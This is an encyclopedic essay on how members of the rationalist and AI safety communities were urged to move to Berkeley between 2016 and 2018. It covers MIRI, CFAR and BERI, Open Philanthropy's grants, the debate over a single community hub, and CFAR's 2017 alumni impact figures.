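# The push to move rationalists and AI safety workers to Berkeley, 2016 to 2018

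## Rationalists, AI safety groups and Berkeley up to 2016

Between about 2016 and 2018, members of the rationalist community and people working on AI safety urged one another to move to Berkeley, California. The rationalist community, which is unrelated to the philosophical school of rationalism, gathered around the blog LessWrong and its themes of clearer reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence. AI safety is work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Two small nonprofits in Berkeley were very important to both groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does AI safety research, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran residential workshops on reasoning. People encouraged the move through workshops, job offers, advertisements for rooms, blog posts and private conversation. The push also started a long argument about whether moving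 was good for the people who went and for the community as a whole.

### From a blog to a community

LessWrong grew out of a group blog, Overcoming Bias, which began in November 2006 with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. In February 2009, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky's posts became the seed material for the new site and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog. The core of LessWrong was the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky on how people fool themselves and how to do it less. At its peak the site drew over 15,000 pageviews a day.

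Wikipedia's *Rationalist community* describes a movement concerned with avoiding cognitive biases and applying Bayesian inference, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. It also lists other common interests, including statistics, transhumanism (the hope of using technology to go beyond human biological limits) and the danger from artificial general intelligence.

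That last interest came before the interest in thinking clearly. Yudkowsky was writing about superhuman AI in the 1990s, and at that stage wanted to bring it about. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky realized between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Most of the worry follows from this. A machine can be good at reaching its goals without having good goals, and if a machine far more capable than people had bad ones, people might be unable to stop it. Such a machine could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

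The LessWrong community was concerned with AI partly because some of its first users came from SL4, Yudkowsky's older mailing list about superintelligent AI and related subjects. Others read the argument for this concern in the essays and found it convincing.

Readers soon began to meet in person. Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, announced a Bay Area meetup on 29 March 2009, a month or so after the site opened. New York also had a strong group, which set weekly goals and held public lectures on the Sequences. LessWrong's *NYC meetup group* puts weekly attendance in November 2017 at around 7 to 15 people, and expresses regret that two members, Raymond and Grace, had left for California.

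Around 2013, many core members stopped posting on LessWrong. The site's *History of Less Wrong* gives the growth of the Bay Area's in-person community as one of the reasons, along with other projects that drew members away. Some prominent writers moved to their own blogs, which anyone could still read, but in-person conversations in Berkeley were harder for people living elsewhere to follow.

The community also overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. In June 2010, GiveWell, a charity evaluator then in New York, looked at the circle around MIRI, which was still called the Singularity Institute. GiveWell (2010) found people there whose values "overlap strongly with ours" and thought the risks from AI deserved serious discussion, but it did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

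### How the organizations came to the Bay Area

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated purpose was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area to "stay in better contact with donors, and cultivate team members and additional collaborators", according to its notice of the move, which LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area* preserves. The notice names just three staff members in the region.

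That winter the investor Peter Thiel led a fundraising challenge that matched gifts up to $100,000. From 2006 the institute ran an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit, at first with Thiel's money and Stanford University's cooperation. The 2005 notice had mentioned Silicon Valley, but by 2011 the institute was in Berkeley. Its offices there were four downtown apartments, according to doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

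The Singularity Institute sold the Singularity Summit and its own name in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the following month. MIRI (2013) explained that the new name suited a shift toward technical research. In practice this research was mathematical, and MIRI's papers over the next few years dealt with decision theory (how an agent should choose) and logical uncertainty (how a reasoner should treat a mathematical statement it has not yet proved or disproved).

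CFAR came out of the same institute. According to a *New York Times* article by Jennifer Kahn, quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Yudkowsky found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and Salamon volunteered in 2011 to work out what to do about it. A week-long "minicamp" followed that May and June. The organization was legally formed in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation and took its present name in 2012, the year people usually give for its founding. It ran seven main workshops in 2013 and nine in 2014, and by July 2017 it had 909 workshop alumni, according to its website. At least officially, it taught reasoning to anyone, and it did not announce a focus on AI safety until December 2016.

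At the end of June 2013, MIRI and CFAR took over a floor together at 2030 Addison Street in downtown Berkeley, half a block from the train station and two blocks from the University of California campus. MIRI (2013), which still called CFAR its "child organization", hoped to get to know the university's professors and students, and to borrow CFAR's rooms during week-long research workshops. It also expected both organizations to gain from contact between "our two communities". MIRI still distinguished its own following from CFAR's, though sharing a floor probably brought them closer together.

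GiveWell arrived in the region the same year. It had decided in 2012 to leave New York, and it reported that its move to San Francisco was complete as of February 2013. Five full-time employees and one part-time employee moved. GiveWell now shared an office with Good Ventures, a young foundation that had begun to follow GiveWell's recommendations. The reasons it gave for moving included working more closely with Good Ventures and testing whether it could reach more major donors in San Francisco than in New York.

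MIRI moved west in 2005 and GiveWell finished its move west in February 2013, both largely to be near people with money. Neither gave the company of other rationalists as a reason, though it later became one of the main things newcomers hoped to find.

### Berkeley is not San Francisco

Participants often call the whole region "the Bay", but the rationalists settled in the East Bay, which includes Berkeley and its larger neighbor Oakland. San Francisco is on the west side of the bay, and Silicon Valley, with most of the large technology companies, is to the south.

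maia (2023), in *PSA*, warned prospective movers that San Francisco loses its rationalists to Berkeley and Oakland just as other cities do, only faster, because the move is easier. A 45-minute train ride turns out to be enough to keep people from each other's dinners. By this account many people put up with awful commutes to jobs across the water so as to live near their friends, while a surprising share worked at East Bay nonprofits. Another resident, who had lived in all three cities, broadly agreed, and added that the best way in was a group house, a rented house that several community members share and often use for events. Most of those were in Berkeley or northern Oakland. A third thought San Francisco had enough rationalists to count as a community of its own.

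These recollections date from 2023, after the pandemic had scattered many of the group houses, but the addresses of MIRI and CFAR support them for the earlier years.

### Money and new employers

In 2015 AI safety began to look less like a concern of only a few people in Berkeley. MIRI helped the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to work on large-scale risks, organize a conference in Puerto Rico that brought the subject mainstream attention. That July the institute's first round of AI safety grants included $111,757 for CFAR to run a workshop for promising AI students. Donations to MIRI and similar organizations were also rising.

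The larger change was funding from the Open Philanthropy Project, which grew out of GiveWell Labs, GiveWell's side project to study causes outside its usual field. Open Philanthropy made grants mainly with Good Ventures' money. In 2016 it gave $304,000 to CFAR's summer program for high school students, $1,035,000 to CFAR itself and $500,000 to MIRI. Six years earlier GiveWell had advised donors to give elsewhere. Open Philanthropy still had reservations about CFAR's management, which it noted when it made the general grant to CFAR.

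In late August 2016, UC Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy granted it $5,555,550 over five years, according to The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016). That was about three quarters of what the funder committed to these Berkeley groups that year.

The center studied value alignment, or how to get AI systems to pursue what people really want. In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Conn (2016) described one line of work in which a system learned a person's goals by observing the person, instead of relying on goals a programmer had written in. Open Philanthropy said it knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI.

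With CHAI, people worried about AI could now come to Berkeley for an ordinary academic career, because Russell wanted to recruit doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. CHAI was not a rationalist organization. Its collaborators included professors at Cornell and Michigan, and joining did not require familiarity with LessWrong.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was incorporated in February 2017 (BERI, 2017). Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's early figures, created it to do odd jobs for researchers on existential risk. He kept it outside any university so that it could help several organizations and move faster than a university can (Long-Term Future Fund, *March 2017*, 2017). For example, when CHAI held its first conference at short notice and outside business hours, the university had no staff free to set up, so BERI hired an event coordinator.

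Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that BERI received a $403,890 grant from Open Philanthropy in July 2017 and a gift of about $5 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that December. In January 2018, BERI gave CFAR $800,000 to help it buy a permanent venue.

### Was there a campaign?

People who lived through these years sometimes describe a campaign to bring everyone to Berkeley. A good example of a literal campaign of this kind is the Free State Project, a scheme to gather libertarians in one American state, which the blogger Scott Alexander pointed to in a comment on mingyuan (2020), *The rationalist community's location problem*. Its organizers drew up a contract under which every signatory promised to move once 20,000 had signed, and they chose New Hampshire after comparing locations and holding a vote.

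Nobody held a vote or set a target for moving to Berkeley, and no central plan has come to light. In 2020, mingyuan wrote that the community of about 300 people could not easily leave even if they wanted to, because each had a job, a lease or a circle of friends there, and no one could decide for the rest.

The closest thing to an organized local effort was the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), which BERI announced in April 2018 with Salamon in charge as a volunteer. BERI did not mention any specific activities in the announcement.

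These people published their reasoning on nearly everything, including fundraising and personal quarrels, so a scheme to relocate hundreds of them would probably have left a trace. The lack of a written plan is not conclusive, though, because private persuasion leaves few records. There was a small set of connected people and institutions, nearly all supported by one funder. Salamon went from MIRI to CFAR and then also to BERI, Critch went from CFAR to BERI, and MIRI and CFAR shared a floor. Someone in Ohio who heard the same advice from a workshop instructor, a recruiter and a favorite blogger might understandably have thought that the three had agreed on it beforehand.

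It is fair to call this a "campaign" because many people pushed in the same direction, though no central organization ran it. The main dates are listed below, and most come from LessWrong and Timelines Wiki.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | 80,000 Hours, a careers group in the effective altruism movement, announces a move to the Bay Area |
| July 2016 | Open Philanthropy grants CFAR $1,035,000 over two years |
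| August 2016 | UC Berkeley launches CHAI |
| December 2016 | Salamon announces CFAR's new focus on AI safety |
| February 2017 | Critch's BERI incorporates |
| May 2017 | The blog *Thing of Things* asks why all the rationalists live in the Bay Area |
| July 2017 | Scott Alexander and the researcher Katja Grace invite readers to live near other rationalists in Berkeley |
| August 2017 | The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes on the dispute over Berkeley's culture |
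| November 2017 | bendini, a LessWrong writer, criticizes the "pilgrimage to Berkeley" |
| December 2017 | CFAR publishes its *2017 Impact Report*, which covers alumni who moved |
| February 2018 | MIRI and CFAR hold their first AI risk workshop for computer scientists |
| March 2018 | REACH, a shared community space, opens in Berkeley |
| April 2018 | BERI announces the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative |

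## The argument for one strong hub

Because nobody was in charge of the push to Berkeley, it spread through arguments that one person could repeat to another. One such argument appears plainly in "What Do We Mean By 'Meetups'?", a February 2018 post by mingyuan, who had run a rationalist group in Chicago. For the post, mingyuan interviewed members and organizers of eight local groups to find out what such groups achieved, and one answer was that they caused people to move to the Bay Area. The argument, as preserved in LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*, was that moving there "is one of the best things a person can do" about existential risk.

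According to the post, a person in the Bay Area could work at organizations with the right goals, live among hundreds of like-minded people, and find collaborators for new projects. The post now recommends "a major hub" instead of the Bay. A hub is a city that holds a large share of a scattered community's people and organizations, so this is a milder claim, since more than one city can qualify.

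People were discussing the subject before 2018. In April 2017, Alyssa Vance opened a Facebook post by observing that many effective altruists had moved to the Bay Area or were thinking of doing so. Ozy Brennan's "Why Do All The Rationalists Live In The Bay Area?" appeared on the blog *Thing of Things* that May. LessWrong dates the debate from about 2016 and leaves open whether it began earlier.

People made the argument more fully in the autumn of 2020, when the pandemic had left them free to choose again where to live. *Location Discussion Takeaways* (November 2020), by mingyuan, who by then worked for MIRI, lists the reasons for living close together. Other people debated those reasons there and under *The rationalist community's location problem*. Mingyuan and the others wrote with hindsight, so their reasons may not be the ones that persuaded people to move in 2017.

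### Reasons to live where the others live

The simplest argument is about jobs. If the organizations doing the most useful work on AI risk are in Berkeley, a person has to live nearby to get a job at one, and that job would do more good than the person's present one, then the person should move. In 2020 mingyuan argued that only a place with so many rationalists could have allowed mingyuan and Oliver Habryka, who had relaunched the LessWrong website, to each work for four different rationalist or effective altruist organizations. Adam Scholl pointed out that the region's many well-paid programming jobs also let people leave an employer without leaving their friends.

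The argument assumes that people have to live nearby before they can get a job, which is doubtful. Vaniver, who worked with Habryka on the relaunch, moved in October 2016 to take a job at MIRI and would not have moved except for an organization of that kind. A general argument for hubs matters mainly to people without an offer, who would be paying Berkeley rent for a while in the hope of getting one. One resident conceded in 2020 that the Bay Area had more openings and mentors than other places, but still not enough for everyone who might come.

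Scholl's safety net was also better for some people than for others. A commenter on *The rationalist community's location problem* guessed from a survey that about half of the LessWrong community worked in software, and thought the other half could probably earn about as much somewhere cheaper. Another resident, replying to *Location Discussion Takeaways*, felt that Berkeley offered no social life outside the rationalists, because everyone else expected agreement with left-wing politics. Someone suggested looking for friends at the university, at startups and among programmers, but the resident was too old for the university and could not code.

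The argument about collaborators is harder to test, because it depends on meetings that nobody planned. New projects need people who trust each other, and that trust mostly comes from spending time together, so a town full of possible partners ought to produce more projects. The example mingyuan gave was the relaunch of LessWrong, which Habryka thought it very unlikely he would have started without knowing Vaniver socially. This was the only such story mingyuan felt confident telling, though mingyuan believed there were probably others.

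Vaniver's recollection of the best-documented case of a hub producing something supports about half of this argument. Habryka made up his mind around New Year 2017, at a house party as far as Vaniver could remember. Living in one city also made it easy to meet the other people with a stake in the site, though Vaniver did not know whether video calls would have worked as well for those meetings. But Vaniver, one of the two people the project needed, had laid the groundwork while living in Austin, Texas, and suspected that living there was a large part of why the website still mattered to Vaniver, since someone living in the hub could have just gone to events in person.

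Another reason to move was that people in Berkeley knew things they had not written down. LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area* includes a comment saying that in-person discussion, for instance at CFAR workshops, "has far outstripped the pace of what's publicly available in blog ...". If so, a reader in another city was falling behind and could catch up only by joining those discussions.

The same premises support an easier remedy, which is to write things down, and the commenter was glad to see somebody doing so. Each move also makes the next a little more attractive, because people who can discuss an idea over dinner have less reason to post it, and the public record gets a little thinner. Some of what the mover gains is therefore information that the remaining readers have lost.

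A commenter in 2020 made a better version of the argument, distinguishing between spreading what rationalists already knew and developing new reasoning techniques. The commenter argued that people developing new techniques need to meet in person and hear about failed experiments as well as successful ones. A commenter from Helsinki was skeptical that many people needed this much contact, and thought LessWrong, some papers and a few events a year would convey much of the knowledge. This commenter added that the best experts on some subjects, such as protection against biological threats, were probably not rationalists.

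Friends and partners were also on mingyuan's list, because mingyuan thought happy and settled people do better work, and that happiness is arguably good in itself. This reason is almost as old as the community. Yudkowsky guessed in the Sequences that if all his readers lived within five miles of each other, the added motivation alone would help them get a lot more done. Someone who later moved to Berkeley recalled that at an elite college full of nice, intelligent people, any conversation about AI risk had to begin with an explanation of the term. Another resident, who had met a long-term partner in Berkeley, thought a hub made it easier to date other rationalists, except for the gender ratio.

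The remaining argument is about coordination, and it would hold even if Berkeley were a bad place to live. If each person mainly wants to be where the others are, a town that many have already chosen is better than a nicer town that few have chosen. In 2020, for example, mingyuan was "pretty sure" of disliking the Bay Area more than the average rationalist there did, and would have moved everyone to Oxford if a magic wand could do it, but still recommended staying because an attempt to move might destroy the community.

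Scott Alexander likewise granted that the Bay Area was a terrible place to live in many ways, and that if the aim were to make existing rationalists happy, they should be somewhere else. He wanted to stay because of the people outside the community. He argued that a top programmer would more readily move there than to a small, cheap city, that effective altruists could get to know professors at Berkeley and Stanford, and that an occasional reader of LessWrong was more likely to live there than in any other place the community might pick. These reasons favor the Bay Area in particular, whereas the coordination argument would have worked equally well for Atlanta if MIRI had stayed in Georgia and everyone had followed it there.

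### How much more is a bigger crowd worth?

Counting the pairs of people who could meet without traveling can make the case for one hub look overwhelming. For example, if 300 people live in one city, they form 44,850 pairs, since a group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If they are split evenly among six cities, the 50 people in each form 1,225 pairs, for a total of 7,350. Bringing everyone together therefore multiplies the number of possible friendships and partnerships by about six.

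But nobody can know 300 people well. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each person has time for 15 close friends or colleagues. One city of 300 people then has room for at most 2,250 close ties (300 times 15, divided by two because each tie joins two people). Six cities of 50 have the same maximum, so by this count the hub adds no close ties. A skeptic in the 2020 discussion reached a similar view, arguing that the two people you see most provide a huge share of the value of company, the next five provide a good amount, and the value drops off after that.

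The hub does offer more choice, which matters a lot to someone looking for something rare. If one rationalist in a hundred would make a suitable co-founder for some unusual project, someone with 49 others in town has about a 39 percent chance that at least one of them is suitable. With 299 others, the chance is 95 percent. But 50 people are plenty for finding a dinner companion or filling a reading group.

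A founder also doesn't have to know all 299 personally. According to mingyuan, people in the Bay Area had several times tried, for fun, to map all the social and professional ties among them, and each time they found that everyone was connected through some chain of acquaintances. A friend of a friend could therefore make the introduction. This helps people who already have friends in the network more than it helps new arrivals who know no one.

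If the argument were a recommendation, I think it would be a good one for founders, specialists and people hoping to meet an unusual partner, but a much weaker one for readers who just want company.

### Good for the mover, good for everyone?

In 2018, mingyuan recommended moving because of what the mover could do for the world. Other people recommended it for the mover's own sake. An organizer in New York wrote that year that a typical rationalist who was heavily invested in the community socially would be personally better off in Berkeley, but that it was unclear whether all this moving was good for the community in the long run. These views are consistent, because a move also affects people who had no say in it.

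Counting possible pairs can overstate the benefit of a move to the hub. When somebody leaves a group of ten for a city with 200 rationalists, the move ends nine possible pairs and creates 200, but most of the 200 already have as many friends as they have time for. The nine left behind lose a tenth of their group, and possibly the person who ran it. Almost all the successful groups in mingyuan's interviews had at least two people doing an organizer's work, and mingyuan thought a group that relied on just one was in a very precarious position. In Chicago in 2015, mingyuan belonged to a group of five whose other four members left for jobs in the Bay Area, but still thought all four had almost certainly been right to go.

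Departures can also lead to more departures. Once a few people have left a local group, those who remain have less reason to stay, and some will move even though they would have preferred the group as it was to either staying or moving now. Each move may be sensible, but together the moves do not prove that people liked the hub better than what they had before. Berkeley's growth is therefore weak evidence that concentration was a good idea.

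The hub also needed the local groups. In mingyuan's account, these groups drew in new rationalists, kept old ones interested and sent some to CFAR workshops before some of these people moved to Berkeley. A commenter on *Location Discussion Takeaways* said the community was in a "weird place" because it got more work done when concentrated but recruited better when spread out, ideally with a healthy group near every major university. The commenter also wanted organizations to publish more so that people far away could catch up.

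People disagreed about how much recruitment happened in local groups. One commenter on *The rationalist community’s location problem* compared Berkeley to a world in which all Catholics lived in Rome and nobody elsewhere cared about Catholicism. Another replied that if each Catholic lived in a different town, the religion would disappear in a generation. The second commenter had organized many meetups but, as far as they could tell, had never converted anyone; the people who came were already rationalists. If that is typical, recruitment happens online and a hub does it little harm. But an organizer in another city remembered being put off for years by the Berkeley gossip on rationalist blogs, and joining only after a local meetup turned out to be full of friendly, fairly normal people. These two recollections can't settle how much recruitment depends on local groups.

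The commenter who brought up Rome, a resident of New Orleans, proposed that people "go home." The commenter argued that someone who reasons carefully about local problems should make more difference where few others do, and that someone with family in a small town may be able to talk to its mayor. The reply was that this assumes people listen to the lone rational person and overlooks the risk that such a person will burn out with no one nearby to share the work.

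The case for a hub is strongest where the work is specialized and few people can do it. AI alignment researchers need colleagues who can find the mistake in a proof, so the advice to go home, where a town council may need a careful reasoner, is less persuasive for them. The case does not automatically extend to rationalists who do other work.

Some critics objected to concentrating people in one place even if it helped the work. One worried in 2020 that a single hub would be a single point of failure, because a bad idea or social norm that took hold there would reach nearly everyone at once. Another, replying to Alexander, thought that what helped the movement grow might harm the aim of reasoning correctly. This commenter also said that it takes more evidence to justify reorganizing your life around a community than reading an interesting blog. That seems right, and it applies as much to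 a person deciding whether to move as to the movement deciding whether to concentrate.

Participants disagreed about how much the community as a whole gained from having one hub. Habryka suspected that without Berkeley the community basically would not exist. In a footnote, mingyuan was less sure, because local groups might have become stronger if they had not kept losing people. Vaniver thought that several rationalist communities would have existed without the hub, perhaps healthier ones, and doubted that the effect on the mission (the participants' word for outward goals such as reducing existential risk) would have been huge. All three had worked in the Bay Area and knew the community well, so their disagreement is a reason to be cautious about any confident answer. Figures on the people who moved, such as those CFAR published in 2017, can only help show how moving affected those people.

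### How the advice sounded

Some people outside Berkeley took the advice to move as a judgment on those who stayed where they were. In 2018 a former resident objected to the idea that one had to live in an expensive, unpleasant city to be rational, and found that idea not very rational. This person had never felt they belonged among the Berkeley rationalists and often told people so. Another organizer, though worn out by departures, had come to treat moving as a sign of initiative and expected the younger members to leave as soon as they developed "agency", the community's word for taking charge of one's life.

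The New York organizer replied to the former resident, denying having told everyone to move and claiming only to have said that people whose social lives revolved around the community were giving up a lot by staying away. Both may have described the same conversations accurately. An organizer who says that a committed rationalist will probably end up in Berkeley is making a prediction, perhaps a correct one, but a listener who has just signed a lease elsewhere can easily take this to mean that he isn't committed.

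Participants had a similar quarrel over money. One advised people to accept that they had to be in the Bay Area if they wanted donations from the technology industry. Another called this coercion, because donors let it be known that serious people lived there, and so people came. The first did not see how declining to give someone money was coercive. Whether or not it was coercion, people seeking funding for projects in other cities were under pressure to move for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their projects.

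Recollections from 2020 are harsher, though some are second-hand. A commenter on *The rationalist community's location problem* who had just read about the earlier years concluded that Berkeley had been "overtly trying to eat other communities". The commenter from New Orleans remembered criticizing the Bay Area online and being told by a well-known effective altruist, in effect, that there was no reason to cater to people who chose to live in the middle of nowhere. These remarks are evidence of how the push felt from a distance, but they don't establish how often anyone in Berkeley meant it that way. Judging by what was written, mingyuan's version was much politer, since it gave reasons and admitted the controversy.

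A later essay, *Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?*, by a writer who lives near Boston, agrees that moving could be worth it for someone with no rationalists nearby, but doesn't assume they should move to Berkeley. Lighthaven is a venue in Berkeley that opened for bookings in 2023, and the essay argues that a visitor could easily mistake enjoying a conference there for wanting to live in the town. It suggests starting by asking the people you enjoyed talking to where they live.

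## CFAR workshops and the alumni who moved

Years before Lighthaven opened, people from other cities could spend about four days with Berkeley rationalists at a standard CFAR workshop. About 23 people attended on average. CFAR's advertisement for a later revival mentioned nature walks, a fire pit and a large house where most participants would stay, as they had in the past. Commenters on LessWrong put the price at $4,000, though CFAR gave scholarships.

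The classes taught techniques for making decisions and working with other people. Goal factoring, for example, means listing the aims behind something you do and looking for a better way to meet each one. In double crux, two people who disagree look for an underlying question whose answer would change their minds. Participants also talked about their careers with the staff and with each other, and several alumni later partly credited those conversations for their new jobs.

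According to *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, which explains Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant, CFAR's largest funder was mainly interested in the workshops because they introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. Open Philanthropy called this "pipeline-building" and hoped that some participants would change their career plans. CFAR's *Metrics and Milestones*, part of the proposal for that grant, describes half of the mission as "pointing competent people at important problems". Open Philanthropy did not list moving to Berkeley as a goal, but many of the organizations working on those problems were there.

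### From a workshop to a job

Many of the alumni CFAR considered most successful had come back repeatedly. In its retrospective on 2017, CFAR (2017) described training twelve alumni as instructors, who then helped teach a series of five workshops and organized one in Seattle by themselves. Other alumni attended a more advanced workshop or the annual reunion in August, and the year ended with an open house at the Berkeley office. Some of these events took place far from California, including two workshops in Prague, but alumni who kept volunteering would still get to know the staff, who worked in Berkeley.

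People who wanted to do AI safety research had a more direct route through the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week training for prospective researchers that CFAR ran and MIRI paid for. CFAR ran such programs for MIRI in 2015 and 2016. In 2017 MIRI no longer needed one, so CFAR ran its own, the AI Summer Fellows Program. Open Philanthropy thought the 2015 program had succeeded in recruiting researchers for MIRI, but it substantially lowered its estimate of the value of that recruiting after evaluating MIRI's work.

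In January 2017, CFAR published case studies of alumni whose work was relevant to existential risk (CFAR 2017). It picked people who had done well, so the case studies can illustrate how a workshop led to a job but not how often that happened.

Stephanie Zolayvar is the clearest example of an alumna who moved. In 2014 she was a software engineer at Google in Seattle and gave money mainly to global poverty charities. That September she attended a CFAR workshop, then trained as a mentor and volunteered at several more workshops. There she got to know people who worked directly on important causes, and began to think she could do the same. In mid-2015 she left Google and moved to the Bay Area to look for such work, which also let her live near friends she had made. She joined Arbital, a startup building a website for discussing complex topics such as existential risk. All four members of its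 team were CFAR alumni.

CFAR's workshops led Zolayvar to move to the Bay Area. She guessed that without CFAR she would still have been in Seattle doing something similar, unless another event had changed her path. She estimated that a third of her progress toward being able to do whatever work she considered important came from CFAR's programs, and two thirds from the rest of the Bay Area community.

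Scott Garrabrant's move had more to do with a job at MIRI. He was a mathematics graduate student at UCLA and had already made progress on some of MIRI's research problems when he attended the 2015 summer program. He had a year of his doctorate left and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral position. After the program, he finished the doctorate in five months and joined MIRI that December. He thought that without the program he would most likely have joined half a year later, but might have taken the academic job instead.

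Other alumni found AI safety work without moving to Berkeley. Jessica Taylor was already part of the Bay Area's rationalist community when she decided at a 2015 workshop to work at MIRI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who became a research associate at MIRI, was a graduate student at UC Berkeley. Victoria Krakovna attended a forerunner of CFAR's workshops in 2011, then started a doctorate in Boston and joined the rationalists there. She co-founded the Future of Life Institute and then went to work on AI safety at the AI company DeepMind.

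### The change of focus in December 2016

CFAR presented itself as neutral between causes until the end of 2016. On 3 December, Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would try to improve thinking "among the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk". Its working view was that poor collective reasoning hindered AI safety more than a shortage of supporters did. It would focus on AI researchers and graduate students who cared about AI safety, effective altruists choosing a career, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works.

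Salamon promised that CFAR would teach general thinking skills and not push its own opinions about AI. She called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, a measure of prediction accuracy in which lower scores are better. She told a commenter that the ordinary workshops would continue, partly because CFAR valued an independent rationality community and partly because it still needed the fees.

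It is hard to say how much of a change this was, because CFAR had been training researchers for MIRI since 2015. In CFAR's follow-up post of 12 December, Salamon admitted having "goofed this up historically", most notably with two colleagues who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organization. She attributed this to poor planning rather than any intention to mislead. A few days later, in the comments on *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016), Salamon described CFAR's proper purpose as "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk" and asked for help stating it more clearly.

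One commenter on the follow-up thought CFAR had played a very important role in bringing people to the Bay Area, and summed up its appeal as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk." The commenter worried that fewer people would come now. Somebody replied that this was fine if those who did come were more relevant to AI safety. Another doubted that CFAR deserved so much credit, since many people at the San Francisco meetup had no connection with it and might have moved to the area for programming jobs.

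The longest objection came from a lawyer who had attended a 2011 minicamp. The lawyer argued that if CFAR's staff worked almost entirely with people concerned about AI and then socialized with rationalists who mostly shared that concern, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that supported it. Progress on AI risk was also very hard to measure, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the methods worked. The lawyer planned to stop donating. A defender of the change answered that people make better plans together when each knows the others are committed to the same goal. Both expected CFAR to become more uniform but disagreed about whether that would improve its work.

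### The 2017 Impact Report

One of Open Philanthropy's milestones for renewing its grant to CFAR was that CFAR publish figures on its impact, especially on alumni who changed their plans. CFAR published them in December 2017 in its *2017 Impact Report*, which its research analyst Dan Keys wrote.

CFAR had surveyed its alumni in May 2016 and again, with more prompts for written answers, in June 2017. It asked whether they were having more positive impact on the world as a result of CFAR and, if so, what they were doing differently. Staff then read each person's answers and counted an "increase in expected impact" (IEI) if three things seemed true:

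- The person's current path was high-impact.
- That path was substantially better than the old one.
- CFAR had played a significant role in the change.

A person could meet the first criterion through expected future work, as long as they were taking concrete steps toward it. Donors could qualify by giving $5,000 to effective charities, if this was $5,000 more than both what they gave before and what they would have given without CFAR. Planning to give 5 percent of their income could also be enough.

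By this standard, 159 of the 894 alumni, or 18 percent, had an IEI. Of these, 32 were donors, 28 had taken steps toward a career in technical AI safety but did not yet have a job or a track record in it, and 27 were on other effective altruist career paths. Another 17 had led or helped to run local groups and events. Only 47 had worked with an established organization in the field: 15 with MIRI, 13 with CFAR or its summer programs for high school students, and 19 with others, such as GiveWell, OpenAI and DeepMind. The remaining eight contributed in other ways.

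CFAR did not say exactly how many people answered the survey, but roughly half of those surveyed didn't, which leaves about 450 who did. Subtracting the 159 gives a comparison group of about 290. This is approximate, partly because CFAR added a few people to the 159 after talking to them. These group sizes can be used to convert the percentages into rough numbers of people.

| | Alumni with an IEI | Respondents without one |
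|---|---|---|
| Size of group | 159 | about 290 |
| Moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR | 29% (about 46 people) | 7% (about 20 people) |
| Volunteered for CFAR or attended an alumni workshop since April 2015 | 35% (about 56 people) | 7% (about 20 people) |

About 66 people told CFAR that it was the reason they had moved. About 70 percent of them had an IEI, compared with about 30 percent of the other respondents. But roughly 113 of the 159 alumni with an IEI did not report moving because of CFAR. Some already lived in the Bay Area, and others worked elsewhere.

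Earlier involvement with rationalists or effective altruists also predicted success. Among alumni whom CFAR had noted as involved before their first program, 32 percent had an IEI, compared with 14 percent of the rest. The overall rate was 18 percent, which implies that only about a fifth of all alumni were in the first group, so most participants were apparently new to the community.

CFAR also rated the size of each IEI from 0.1 to 10. People working with MIRI or the other AI and effective altruist organizations had the highest average rating, and moving to the Bay Area still predicted impact when CFAR weighted IEIs by size. Keys thought the ratings helped only a little, because the true differences between people probably spanned more than a factor of 100 and the total depended heavily on whether the most successful person counted as a 10, an 80 or a 200.

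### What the link with moving can show

The simplest explanation for the 29 and 7 percent figures is that moving made people more useful, but there are several others. Keys gave one in the report, warning that people who were especially excited about rationality and effective altruism might be more likely both to move and to have a high impact. Such people might have done nearly as well in Seattle.

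Both measures also depend on CFAR's influence. Alumni could have an IEI only if CFAR had played a significant part in changing their path, and the survey counted only moves that people made because of CFAR. Someone who credits CFAR with one big decision will probably credit it with others, so some link between moving and having an IEI would appear even if living in Berkeley had no effect on anyone's work. A fairer test would have compared all the alumni who moved, for whatever reason, with all those who stayed.

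Some alumni found the job first and then moved for it. CFAR did not break down the movers by type of work, but in the extreme case that all 28 people it listed under MIRI and its own programs had moved for that work, about 18 of the other 131 alumni with an IEI would have moved, or 14 percent. That is twice the rate in the comparison group instead of four times. The real reduction must be smaller, since several of MIRI's researchers already lived nearby.

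The comparison group also includes some 110 people, about a quarter of all respondents, who counted as having no IEI only because CFAR knew too little about them. People who barely filled in the survey may have moved without mentioning it. If none of the 110 mentioned a move, about 11 percent of the others without an IEI did, which still leaves a large gap between the groups.

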